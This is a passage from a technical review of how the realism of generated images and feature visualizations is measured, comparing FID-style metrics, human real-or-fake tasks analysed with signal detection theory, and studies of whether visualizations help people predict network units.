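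| Images | Generators | FID | Same distance, DINOv2 features | CMMD | SAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 13 | −0.96 | −0.98 | −0.96 | −0.77 |
| ImageNet | 11 | +0.37 | −0.76 | −0.67 | −0.69 |
| LSUN Bedroom | 7 | −0.15 | −0.93 | −0.98 | −0.96 |
| FFHQ faces | 9 | −0.61 | −0.50 | −0.20 | −0.90 |

DINOv2 features clearly help on ImageNet and bedrooms. The strongly guided DiT, which had by far the worst FID of the eleven generators, probably accounts for much of the +0.37 for FID on ImageNet, but the improvement is still large. DINOv2 features don't help on faces. With nine generators, an absolute correlation must reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant, and neither FID nor its DINOv2 version does. The evidence for DINOv2 is therefore weakest on faces, the images researchers use most to test counterfactual methods.

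Ristori and colleagues compute SAS by training a separate classifier for each generator to tell its images from real ones. They combine the classifier's accuracy with a measure of how strongly individual pixels affect its decisions. The result on faces is impressive, but SAS does worse than the other three on CIFAR10. Each classifier also needs 45,000 real and 45,000 generated images for training, which rules SAS out for most studies of explanations. Nobody else appears to have tested it yet.

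The choice of real images also matters. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) used more computation to generate each image, which made the images visibly sharper but worsened their FID against COCO, a varied collection of photographs. They found that FID tends to improve with image quality when the real images are similar to each other, but can get worse when they are diverse. This fits the table's results for faces and ImageNet, but not for bedrooms.

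### Medical features and medical experts

In *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation*, Woodland, Castelo and colleagues (2023) found that adapting FID to scans by replacing Inception-v3 with a network trained on medical images worsened its agreement with experts.

The researchers trained sixteen GANs, one for each combination of four data augmentation methods and four datasets (chest X-rays, liver CT, brain MRI and heart MRI). Five specialists with medical degrees judged ten real and ten generated images per GAN. The researchers then computed the Fréchet distance with seven networks trained on ImageNet and four trained on RadImageNet, a database of 1.35 million annotated scans.

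On chest X-rays, all seven ImageNet networks ranked the four GANs in the same order as three radiologists who had looked at 35 X-rays from each GAN. One RadImageNet network gave first place to the GAN trained without augmentation, although a thoracic radiologist saw obviously distorted anatomy in several of its images. On liver scans, three of the four RadImageNet networks gave last place to the GAN that the specialists had found most realistic.

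The evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Woodland and colleagues call one correlation between an ImageNet-based distance and the specialists' ratings significant, but its p-value of 0.064 is above their threshold of 0.05. Each GAN's acceptance rate is based on only 50 answers (five people, ten generated images each), so its standard error is about 7 percentage points. The human evaluations also differ from each other, since the specialists accepted 48% of the X-rays from the GAN without augmentation, which tied for the best result, while the radiologists ranked the same GAN third. The RadImageNet-based score that favored this GAN was therefore further from the radiologists' judgment than from the specialists'.

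Still, training a network on scans doesn't necessarily make it better at evaluating them. Woodland and colleagues suggest that networks trained to detect disease may focus on small regions and so be poorly suited to evaluating a whole image. That focus might be an advantage when only a lesion has changed in a counterfactual, but their experiment can't show whether it is, because it included no edited scans.

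### Texture, and pairs of images

Part of the disagreement may come from texture. A network that learns to recognize objects can largely ignore fine texture, since a dog is still recognizable in a slightly smoothed photograph. *TRIG* proposes a score based on a network trained for texture instead. This network starts with the discriminator of a GAN trained on photographs of textures, and adds layers that learn to find regions of real photographs that the researchers have blurred, filtered or covered with artificial noise.

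The first test used 600 images that people had rated for realness in *RAISE* (Mukherjee, Dubey and Paul, 2025). *TRIG* sorted these images by rating into 24 groups and computed the distance from each group to 1,000 photographs. The rank correlation with the ratings was −0.75 for *TRIG*'s score and +0.27 for FID, so FID tended to rise with rated realness when it should have fallen. But each group had only about 25 images, far too few for a usable FID, so the positive correlation reflects the test's design more than a flaw in FID.

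The second test is better. Twenty-four people made 4,800 choices between pairs of images from generators trained on ImageNet. The resulting ranking correlated at −0.75 with the new score, −0.68 with CMMD and +0.47 with FID. However, the participants chose the image with the more realistic texture, which is what the new score is meant to measure. The result also seems fragile, because the correlation with the new score changed from −0.75 to +0.30 when the researchers left artificial noise out of the training.

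Its most useful output for explanations may be the map it gives for each image, which marks where the texture looks unnatural. When the researchers blurred areas of real photographs, the map picked out those areas. For every generator they tested, the main object had less natural texture than the background, while in real photographs the object's texture was slightly more natural. A map like this could show whether the edited part of a counterfactual stands out from the rest of the image, though nobody has yet tested it on one.

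Fukiage (2026), in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, uses the generators themselves to score naturalness. A diffusion model learns by predicting the noise added to an image, and its prediction error, the loss, roughly indicates how unusual the image is to the model. Across 25 generators, the loss on a single image had almost no relation to how natural people found it, because the loss depends mostly on the image's content and complexity.

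Comparing two versions of the same image worked much better. Fukiage flipped the eyes and mouth in 140 portraits, which looks grotesque in an upright face but is hard to notice when the whole face is upside down. In computer-rendered scenes, the edits mirrored shadows, reflections or the central object so that the lighting no longer made sense. The images were rated for naturalness by 248 observers. The median correlation between the increase in loss after editing and the drop in rating was 0.75 for faces and 0.33 for scenes. The best generators reached 0.84 and 0.64. Five standard measures of the difference between two images, including LPIPS, had medians of 0.10 and 0.25. Quality scores that need no original did even worse, at 0.09 and 0.01.

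Much of the correlation for faces comes from the difference between upright and upside-down faces. When Fukiage subtracted each group's average from both the increases in loss and the drops in rating, the median correlation across all faces fell to 0.41 and the highest fell to 0.53. For upright faces alone, the median was 0.49.

The method looks promising for counterfactuals, which also come in pairs, but it has two problems. Fukiage deliberately avoided adding or removing anything, because removing a shadow, for instance, can lower the loss even though the scene becomes less natural. A counterfactual that removes a beard or a lesion would probably cause the same problem. Many counterfactual methods also use a diffusion model. If an evaluator computed the loss with that same model, the loss would probably be low even for pictures that people found unnatural.

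### Can a model predict the ratings?

Researchers can train a network on human judgments of realism rather than rely on a distance that may not match them. The network can score each image, which FID can't do. Mukherjee and colleagues built their set of 600 images for this purpose, using 120 photographs and 480 images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older diffusion model. 47 people rated the images for realness on a scale from 0 to 100. Photographs averaged 77 and generated images 61, with ratings for both spread over the full range.

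The best predictor was an adapted version of JOINT, a network that other researchers had trained to predict the naturalness of generated images. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the average ratings on 90 images that it had not trained on. Without the adaptation, JOINT's correlation was 0.30, although its developers had reported 0.82 on their own images. A simple decision tree that used 55 hand-made features, such as colour and edge statistics, got about 0.50.

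JOINT lost most of its accuracy on the new dataset, dropping from 0.82 to 0.30, even though both datasets contain generated images with human ratings of much the same quality. A counterfactual retinal scan or a feature visualization differs much more from JOINT's training images. A team that wanted a predictor for such images would first have to collect its own ratings, perhaps for several hundred images, and then more ratings to check the predictor, so it would have run a human study anyway. The effort could still be worthwhile for a team that wants to compare dozens of versions of the same method.

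A multimodal model, which accepts both images and text, might not need the training, because one can ask it whether a picture looks real and what is wrong with it. None of the studies discussed here tests whether its answers match those of observers. The nearest evidence comes from Fukiage, who included some multimodal models among twelve networks used only to measure the distance between original and edited images. The best five of those networks agreed with people fairly well (a median of 0.66 for faces and 0.49 for scenes), but less well than the best five generators (0.82 and 0.60). We can infer little from these results about how a multimodal model would answer a direct question.

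Anyone using a model to judge realism should first compare its answers with people's, using the same images and the same question. The set should include both photographs and images with small defects in known places, so that a model that calls everything real doesn't look accurate. They should also check the model's explanations, because it could give the right verdict but point to the wrong defect.

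### FID as a coarse filter

The best case for FID starts with an experiment on liver scans in *Evaluating the Performance of StyleGAN2-ADA on Medical Images*. Woodland, Wood and colleagues (2022) trained four versions of the same GAN and tested them on five people with a background in medical physics. As FID fell from 10.43 in the worst version to 5.06 in the best, the share of generated scans that participants took for real rose from 29% to 55%, a correlation of −0.91. With only four points, a correlation of that size would have a two-sided p-value of about 0.09, but the result agrees with the face experiment.

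FID seems to work when the generators are closely related or the differences between them are large. Its correlations with human error rates also fit this pattern. The generators' FIDs ranged from 1.8 to 48 on CIFAR10, where the correlation was almost perfect, but only from 1.8 to 5.2 on bedrooms, where FID failed. Some of the apparent difference between kinds of image may just reflect how far apart the generators were.

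FID takes little compute and is a reasonable way to choose between checkpoints of one generator or to spot a training run that has failed badly. It is a poor way to rank generators with similar scores, especially a GAN against a diffusion model. Small differences are least informative when the scores are already very low. *FeaTok* (2026) cites an FID of 1.68 for real ImageNet validation photographs against the training set, and reports that people can still clearly tell generated images from real ones when the generator scores below that. In the comparison from *TRIG*, one generator scored 1.482, while a second set of real photographs scored 1.491.

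A bad FID isn't always a reason to discard a method, so it's sensible to look at the images first. People found the strongly guided DiT images more realistic than the others, despite their much worse FID. This matters for feature visualization, where a set of images made for a few units has little variety by design, which can worsen its FID.

Even when FID ranks models correctly, it doesn't measure how many people will mistake an image for a real one. Woodland and colleagues also showed images from their best version, mixed with real scans, to seven radiologists and radiation oncologists. On average they accepted 42% of the generated scans as real, but individual rates ran from 14% to 76%. The same clinicians accepted 72% of the real scans, so they could tell the two apart reasonably often, and the paper overstates the generator's performance when it describes 42% as close to random guessing.

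### How far this applies to explanations

The kinds of defect that Nierula and colleagues describe are worrying for counterfactual faces because they occur where the edits happen. Making someone look older requires redrawing the skin, and adding or removing glasses requires redrawing the area around the eyes. If the regions that most influence FID are typically not on the face, as Stein and colleagues found, errors in the skin or around the eyes could easily have little effect on the score. It is harder to say how often these errors would occur. A counterfactual often keeps most of a real photograph, so less can go wrong, but people who use it can study it next to the original for much longer than 350 milliseconds and will probably notice more of the errors.

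When a paper compares a GAN-based counterfactual method with a diffusion-based one, the experiment with 41 generators is the relevant evidence, and there FID often ranked the generators in the wrong order. The agreement within one face generator's training run is more relevant to a team tuning a single method. The experiments on scans cover whole generated images, so they don't show how well FID, with any features, detects a lesion that a counterfactual method has only half removed.

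The results carry over least well to feature visualizations. Most don't look like photographs, so observers would reject nearly all of them in a real-or-fake test whatever their FID. Optimizing pixels can also lower FID without making a picture look natural, which is less of a problem for ordinary generators. The noise images from Alfarra and colleagues showed this, and in *What FID Hides* (2026), 512 unrecognizable images made in a similar way got a better FID than real photographs in the same test (24.7 against 58.6). DeepInversion and VITAL also match feature statistics, but they use the network they are explaining and add other constraints. Their images are far better as a result, but a low FID is still weak evidence that people will find them natural.

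*Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance* (2026) compares FID, human judgments and practical usefulness for satellite images. Low-level changes that people hardly noticed had a large effect on the automated scores. How well a program could then label the land cover was largely unrelated to either the scores or the human judgments. An explanation's realism can likewise be a poor guide to its faithfulness. In all the experiments described here, people judged whether an image or its texture looked real or natural, but never had to say which feature it showed or what had changed from the original.

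## Testing realism with human observers

The simplest way to test realism with human observers is to mix generated images with real ones and ask which are which. Observers can judge one image at a time, choose between two, pick out the generated image among three, or rate each image on a scale. The same people can get very different scores on the same images depending on the task, so a percentage means little unless the task is reported with it. Most of the evidence again comes from images that were not explanations, but the same methods apply to explanations.

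### One image at a time

*HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) turned the single-image task into a standard procedure for comparing generators. Each observer judges 50 generated and 50 real images without a time limit, knowing that half are fake. The score is the observers' error rate, so a higher score is better for the generator, and pure guessing gives 50% on average.

StyleGAN, a GAN trained here to produce celebrity portraits of 64 × 64 pixels, had the best score, 50.7%. Observers accepted 62.2% of its faces as real, but they also accepted 60.7% of the photographs. They could barely tell the two apart and tended to answer "real". Zhou and colleagues call any score above 50% "hyper-realism", meaning that generated images look more real than real ones. The 95% confidence interval for StyleGAN's score runs from 48.2% to 53.1%, so the score is not evidence of hyper-realism. On much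 larger portraits, StyleGAN's best score was 27.6%.

This task is a good choice when the people who will use an explanation see one image on its own. It also gives every image its own acceptance rate, which makes the worst ones easy to find. It is fairly inexpensive, as Zhou and colleagues spent $60 per generator on 30 observers working ten minutes each. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) describes HYPE as more reliable than automated scores, but hard to scale and unsuitable for monitoring a generator during training.

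### Why the test needs real images

Suppose observer A calls 60% of the fakes and 40% of the real images fake, while observer B calls 80% of the fakes and 65% of the real images fake. A mistakes fakes for real images twice as often as B does (40% against 20%), but B catches more fakes mainly because B is more inclined to call any image fake.

Signal detection theory separates an observer's ability from their bias. It assumes that every image gives the observer some impression of fakeness, which varies even among images of the same kind. Impressions from real images form one bell curve, and those from generated images form another. The observer answers "fake" whenever the impression passes a personal threshold. *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering* applies the theory to tasting food, where saliva and memory add to the variation.

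The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ (d-prime):

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of generated images that the observer calls fake, and $F$ is the share of real images that the observer calls fake. The function $z$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. For the two observers,

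$$d'_A = 0.253 - (-0.253) \approx 0.51 \qquad d'_B = 0.842 - 0.385 \approx 0.46$$

The two observers are almost equally good at telling real images from fakes, and A is slightly better. Without real images in the test, the evaluator would know only that one observer accepted 40% of the fakes and the other 20%, and would probably draw the wrong conclusion.

The criterion $c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(z(H)+z(F)\right)$ measures the position of the threshold. It is 0 for A and −0.61 for B, and here a negative value means a bias towards "fake". The meaning of the sign varies between papers because it depends on which answer counts as a hit. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) counts a correct "real" as a hit, so its negative values mean a bias towards "real".

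Percent correct takes real images into account, but a strong bias still distorts it. An observer with a d′ of 1 and no bias gets 69% right when half the images are fake. If the same observer calls an image fake only on strong evidence, and so rejects 16% of the fakes and 2% of the real images, the figure drops to 57%. However, d′ can't be calculated directly from rates of 0% or 100%, where $z$ is infinite. The evaluator therefore needs a small correction for an observer who never rejects a photograph, such as adding 0.5 to each count of "fake" answers and 1 to each number of images.

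### Faces that look more real than photographs

In some experiments, people judge generated faces to be real more often than photographs. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, showed people 80 photographs and 80 StyleGAN3 faces, one at a time for up to ten seconds. Two untrained groups with ordinary face-recognition ability correctly identified only 30% and 31% of the generated faces. Their overall accuracy was below chance, and because there were equal numbers of both kinds of image, they must have judged photographs to be generated even more often than they did the generated faces. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* cites several other studies that found the same effect, including one in which people rated generated faces as more realistic than real ones.

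The effect doesn't appear in every study. Ivory and colleagues used faces from a diffusion model, and their 172 participants accepted about 74% of the photographs as real but only 43% of the generated faces, with a mean d′ of 0.85. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* by Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026), people correctly classified about 65% of each kind, with no bias toward either answer. Those faces came from a commercial website, and the researchers had removed the colour and cropped out the hair. Ivory and colleagues point out that the earlier results came from GAN faces. Gray and colleagues report a proposed explanation, that GAN faces look more average and familiar than real ones, but the choice of photographs probably also matters.

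People who score below chance are responding to some difference between real and generated images but attaching the wrong label to it, which makes their d′ negative. In the experiment by Gray and colleagues, about five minutes of examples and feedback brought performance above chance. Observers could also score below chance on counterfactual faces. If a method smooths the skin whenever it edits a portrait, they might accept its images as real more often than photographs, even though every edit leaves a visible trace.

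### Choosing between two images

In a pair task, the observer sees a real image and a generated one and says which is which. An observer who guesses will be right 50% of the time on average. Gray and colleagues explain that the main advantage of this task is that a general tendency to answer "real" can't affect the result, because the observer must choose one of the two images. A preference for the image on the left can still affect it, so the evaluator should randomize the sides.

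Under the same theory, the expected share of correct answers is

$$P_{\text{pair}} = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ reverses $z$ and turns standard deviations back into a share. A d′ of 1 gives 76%, compared with 69% for an unbiased observer who sees single images. A higher score on pairs is therefore expected even when the difference between real and generated images is no easier to see.

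In *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning*, Mohr, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 26 medical students and 16 doctors pairs of chest X-rays. Each pair contained a real X-ray and a version altered to show the same patient with a different diagnosis. The possible diagnoses were pneumonia, pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and healthy. Participants knew which diagnosis each image was meant to show and had to decide which image was real. Their mean accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 63.7% when they judged single X-rays in another part of the study. Mohr and colleagues suggest that the direct comparison made the task easier.

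The numbers don't support that. The study measured accuracy as the average position of a slider that participants moved between the two answers, with 100 at the correct end, not as the share of correct choices. A group that always leaned cautiously towards the right image could score 67, and so could a group that was always certain but wrong in a third of the trials. Even if the figures were shares of correct answers, 63.7% on single images with unbiased responses would mean a d′ of 0.70, and the formula would give 69% on pairs.

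These X-rays came from a causal model of disease and were meant for teaching, not for explaining a classifier. Still, they are true counterfactuals of individual patients, and people recognized them moderately well. Showing the original beside its altered version is a demanding test, because any difference between them must come from the edit. If users will never see the original, an unrelated real image is a better comparison.

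### Finding the generated image among three

With three images, the guessing rate falls to one third. Observers who know the signs of a generated image can pick whichever image shows them most strongly, and at a d′ of 1 they should be right about 63% of the time. Observers who don't know the signs can only pick the image that differs most from the other two. At the same d′, they should be right about 42% of the time, because the two real images often differ more from each other than the generated image does from the real image most like it.

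Food scientists call this kind of odd-one-out task the triangle test. Assessors get three samples, two of them the same, and look for the odd one. According to *An Overview of Sensory Characterization Techniques*, it was first used for whiskeys and beers. Published results agree with the theory. In *Replacing Corn and Wheat in Layer Diets with Hulless Oats*, nearly half the tasters picked out the egg from hens on a different diet, with d′ values of 1.41 and 1.52. The formula for the triangle test predicts 51% correct answers at a d′ of 1.5. If the tasters had known exactly which flavour to look for, the same d′ would have given about 77%.

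An evaluator therefore has to convert percentages to d′ with the formula or table for the task the observers performed, as *A study on sensory properties of sodium reduction and replacement* explains. If observers looking for any difference were correct 42% of the time, using the table for observers who knew the signs would give a d′ of about 0.3 instead of 1.

The odd-one-out task may be harder with images than with eggs. The two real images in a trial usually show different people, so they differ in many ways unrelated to realism, and an observer who looks for any difference may choose the most unusual person. Showing labelled examples beforehand helps, as does asking "Which image is generated?" instead of "Which image is different?" Evaluators should report both the instructions and the examples, since these can change the result by 20 percentage points. The same applies to the odd-one-out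 task in which ophthalmologists looked for generated retinal images.

| Task | Guessing rate | Correct at d′ = 1 | Answers needed to show this | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image, real or fake | 50% with equal numbers | 69% without bias | 40 | Users will see one image alone |
| Pair, pick the fake | 50% | 76% | 21 | Bias is a concern, or the original is available |
| Three images, known signs | 33% | 63% | 16 | Lucky guesses are a concern and observers have seen examples |
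| Three images, any difference | 33% | 42% | about 200 | Nobody can say in advance what a defect looks like |
| Rating scale | None | No right answer | Not applicable | Images are obviously artificial |

The fourth column gives about how many independent answers are needed for an 80% chance of beating the guessing rate in a one-sided test at the 5% level. Since the tasks use one, two or three images per answer, the top three rows all require 40 to 48 image views, so the choice between those three tasks should depend on how people will use the explanation. Looking for any difference requires about 600 image views.

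### Ratings

A rating scale suits most feature visualizations because it can show that one method's images look more natural than another's, even when observers would reject both. But the ratings have no fixed meaning. In *Interpretation of AI-Generated vs. Human-Made Images*, AI-generated images averaged 3.58 out of 5 for realism and human-made images averaged 4.22, so much of the gap between 3.58 and a perfect score is not due to AI generation. People who worked with images professionally gave higher ratings to both kinds, which makes scores from different groups hard to compare.

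The wording of the question also matters. In *SurgRFO*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated X-rays of patients with surgical objects left inside the body. Two radiologists rated the quality of real and generated X-rays from 1 to 5, and neither rated the two kinds significantly differently (p = 0.17 and 0.22). Hu and colleagues conclude that the realism was comparable. But when the radiologists were asked which images were real, they judged only 30% and 25% of the generated ones to be real. The quality of real X-rays from an operating room can be poor, so similar quality ratings don't show that the generated ones look real.

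An evaluator can convert ratings of real and generated images into the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For one observer, the AUC is the share of all real–generated pairs in which the real image got the higher realism rating, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5. The AUC doesn't change if an observer is equally generous with every image, and it means nearly the same thing as a percentage from a pair task.

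### How long observers look, and how long they take

HYPE also has a timed version, which starts by showing an image for 500 milliseconds, followed by four distorted patterns that stop the observer's visual system from processing it further. The exposure gets shorter after correct answers and longer after errors, within a range of 100 to 1,000 milliseconds. The score is the exposure at which the observer settles, which in theory is where 75% of answers are correct. For StyleGAN's large portraits, the score was 363 milliseconds with a setting that limits variety to improve quality, and 241 milliseconds without it.

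The procedure takes an hour per observer instead of ten minutes, and it can't distinguish between poor generators. Two of them scored near the minimum exposure of 100 milliseconds, although the untimed version gave them clearly different error rates of 10.0% and 3.8%. The step sizes are also worth checking before copying the procedure. If the exposure changes after every answer, accuracy settles at 75% only when the step up after an error is three times the step down after a correct answer. The paper gives the reverse, 10 milliseconds up and 30 down.

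Short exposures measure first impressions, and people find more defects when they look for longer. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) randomly varied the display time. People correctly classified about 72% of both the generated and the real images after one second, and about 77% after five. Accuracy on real images then levelled off, while accuracy on generated ones reached 80% at ten seconds and 82% at twenty. From one second to twenty, these figures correspond to a rise in d′ from about 1.2 to about 1.7.

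Ivory and colleagues suggest that longer viewing may not help much, because their participants beat chance after seeing each face for only 2.75 seconds. But they showed every face for the same length of time, so the experiment with random display times is better evidence about the effect of viewing time. A test of explanations should give participants at least as much time as a real user would take.

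Response times may contain information that accuracy doesn't. In the experiment by Sulimani and colleagues, people were equally accurate on generated faces and photographs, but took 1,600 milliseconds on average for the generated faces and 1,707 for the photographs. Researchers often treat a slow answer as a sign of doubt, as Nierula and colleagues did with faces from good checkpoints. Sulimani and colleagues found no significant relation between confidence and response time, but each participant rated their confidence only once, after the whole task, so the ratings can't show whether a person was less sure of their slower answers. Their correlation between confidence and accuracy also needs caution, because it is printed as −0.46 with a p-value of 0.740, which would fit −0.046.

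If confidence matters, it is better to ask for it after every image. Ivory and colleagues did so on a scale from 1 to 5, and mean confidence was 3.83 for correct answers about faces and 3.51 for wrong ones. The difference is useful for comparing one person's answers, but it doesn't mean that confident people are better observers. In the chest X-ray study, participants' average confidence on pairs had no relation to their average accuracy.

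### Why failing to beat chance isn't enough

Researchers often conclude that observers can't tell generated images from real ones because the observers' accuracy was not significantly above chance. A small study can easily produce that result even when the difference is visible. A recent example is *MATS* by Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), which describes a system that adds synthetic tumors to healthy CT scans. A medical counterfactual also changes one part of a real scan, although the tumors in this study weren't explanations.

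Four radiologists each judged 20 real and 20 synthetic volumes. They were right in 90 of 160 answers (56.3%), which Shi and colleagues report is not significantly different from 50% (p = 0.21). Shi and colleagues conclude that the radiologists "did not reliably separate" the two kinds, and note that the radiologists mistook 72.5% of the synthetic volumes for real ones.

That 72.5% is less impressive given that the radiologists accepted 85% of the real volumes. They rejected 27.5% of the synthetic volumes and 15% of the real ones, which gives a d′ of 0.44, about the same as observer B's, but they had a strong bias towards answering "real". The p-value also seems too high. A binomial test on 90 correct answers out of 160 gives about 0.13, and a direct comparison of the two rejection rates gives between 0.05 and 0.08, depending on the test. All these calculations treat the answers as independent,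 but they aren't, because they came from four people.

The uncertainty in d′ matters more than the p-value. A rough 90% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.81. At the upper end, the radiologists would pick out the synthetic tumor from a pair 72% of the time. The study is therefore compatible with anything from almost no visible difference to a fairly obvious one.

Near-chance results in radiology often have wide confidence intervals. *Synthetic Data in Radiological Imaging* (Sizikova, Badal et al., 2024) describes a test in which five radiologists compared natural breast masses with inserted ones. Their average AUC on ordinary mammograms was 0.54, but the confidence interval reached 0.66.

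An equivalence test requires evidence that there is no important difference. Before collecting any answers, the evaluator sets a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The margin could be a d′ of 0.5 in either direction, where +0.5 corresponds to 64% correct on pairs. It needs a negative side because people who consistently mistake fakes for real images are also responding to a difference. The evaluator then calculates a 90% confidence interval and claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. This amounts to two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

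With that margin, the tumor study would fail, because 0.81 is well above 0.5. It would pass with a margin of 0.9, so the evaluator has to choose the margin in advance and justify it by how people will use the images. A stricter margin requires more answers. If there is no difference, a pair task needs about 110 independent answers for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 0.5, and about 435 with a margin of 0.25. Repeated answers from the same people count for less, so in practice a study needs more.

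Rare defects have little effect on observers' overall score, just as they have little effect on FID. If 5% of fakes have a severe defect, and observers catch all of these but guess on every other image, their d′ is only 0.06, and the method can pass. Counting how many observers rejected each image reveals these defects.

Careless observers who answer at random have a d′ of zero, which makes any method look perfect. The evaluator should mix in some fakes with known defects that an attentive person would notice, and leave these fakes out of the main calculation. If observers miss them, passing the equivalence test is not evidence that the method's output is realistic.

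## Testing whether feature visualizations help people predict a unit

If a feature visualization shows a viewer what excites a unit, the viewer should be able to predict how the unit will respond to a new photograph. Researchers can check the prediction by running the photograph through the network. This is more useful for feature visualizations than a real-or-fake test, which doesn't measure what viewers learn from an image. Misleading visualizations lower viewers' prediction scores, even when someone has altered the network to produce them.

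*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as the gain in correct predictions:

$$U = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

The subtracted term is easy to neglect. People can often predict a unit's response fairly well without understanding the unit, and their accuracy depends on the task and the network.

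### Choosing the photograph that excites the unit

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first study to test whether feature visualizations help people predict what excites units inside a network. It used GoogLeNet, an older ImageNet classifier also called Inception V1. In each trial, the participant saw nine reference images that strongly excite one channel and nine that excite it least. The participant chose which of two new photographs, one from the top of the channel's ranking and one from the bottom, seemed likely to excite the channel. The reference images were either synthetic, made by gradient ascent with a popular method by Olah and colleagues, or photographs from ImageNet.

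Ten participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. Without any references, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a simple baseline for the visualizations. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, at 72% against 91%. People with experience of such networks did no better than lay people. Channels hand-picked for their clear visualizations were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones.

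The researchers chose the new photographs from the extremes of each ranking to measure the best performance people could reach. The figures therefore give little evidence of how well people would do with photographs that activate a channel moderately, which are far more common.

One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage as references, because the participant has to choose between photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want explanations in order to understand how networks respond to natural images. That is a good reason to test on photographs, but participants can still choose correctly just by matching similar pictures. Someone who sees nine dogs and then picks the dog may have no idea whether the channel responds to ears, fur or the lawn.

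### Covering part of the photograph

Feature visualizations are supposed to help people predict a unit's response by showing its cause without everything that usually accompanies it. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim on GoogLeNet. They took a photograph that strongly excites a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square over a different part. One square was placed where it reduced the unit's activity most, and the other where it reduced the activity least. Participants had to pick the copy that still excited the unit more.

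Each of five groups of 50 online participants saw different references:

| Reference images | Correct |
|---|---|
| Synthetic visualizations | 68% (67% in the body of the paper) |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred outside one important patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

All the groups with references did significantly better than the group without them, but no kind of reference was clearly better than the others. By the formula above, the visualizations added about 8 percentage points.

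Participants without references could reach 60% because some simple rules beat chance without any knowledge of the unit. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is uncovered would have given 63%, and so would always choosing the copy whose square hides the more uniform area. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores, since the two lead researchers took the test themselves and did only 1 to 6 points better.

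The task may still underestimate what people learned. The researchers acknowledge that a square of fixed size can't precisely cover an eye or a stripe. People also tended to do better when the two squares had clearly different effects on the unit, so some errors came from trials in which the copies excited it almost equally.

### More networks, and a score without participants

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the choice between two photographs again to compare nine networks, the largest of which had 13 times as many parameters as GoogLeNet. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units.

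Photographs helped people more than visualizations did for every network. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not significant. Units in newer and larger networks were no easier to predict than those in GoogLeNet. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers tested people on less extreme photographs, so the 80% is also a best case.

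Visualizations of an adversarially robust ResNet-50 helped people significantly more than those of the ordinary ResNet-50, though photographs were still far more helpful. Visualizations also tended to be less helpful for networks that classify ImageNet more accurately. This trend may be due to the visualization method as much as the networks, because researchers had developed most of the method's settings on GoogLeNet, and Zimmermann and colleagues could readjust only the most important ones for each network.

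Collecting so many answers is expensive. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) proposed an automated score that replaces the participant's judgement with a measure of the perceptual similarity between images. They report that the score correlates well with existing human answers. The workshop version, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, adds that a new experiment with people supported the score's predictions. The Brendel Group's accompanying website reports that the score reproduces the human ranking of the networks.

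Researchers can use a score like this to check every unit in a network instead of about 80. But the score imitates one task, and its agreement with the human ranking is only as useful as that ranking. If people can choose correctly without understanding the unit, a program that compares images probably can too.

### Answering by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that people can choose the right photograph without knowing what a unit responds to. In one of their examples, the images that excite a unit most have no feature that is easy to name, but the images that excite it least make it obvious that the unit isn't a corn detector. A participant can answer correctly by rejecting the photograph that resembles the least exciting images.

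To measure the effect, Colin and colleagues repeated the task for two of the nine networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, but replaced the most exciting reference images with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking. These carry almost no information about what excites the unit, so people who relied on them should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 (62 participants, 2,480 trials) and 53.6% on ViT-B/32 (46 participants, 1,840 trials), both significantly above chance.

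In the original comparison, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract each network's own baseline:

$$83 - 60.0 = 23.0 \qquad\qquad 80 - 53.6 = 26.4$$

ViT-B/32 now ranks higher (the paper prints its difference as 27) because the baselines differ by 6.4 points and the original scores by only 3.

Subtraction isn't the only reasonable correction, though. Someone who would get 60% by elimination has only 40 points left to gain, while someone who would get 53.6% has 46.4. The results as a share of the possible gain, or as a difference in d′, are:

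| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
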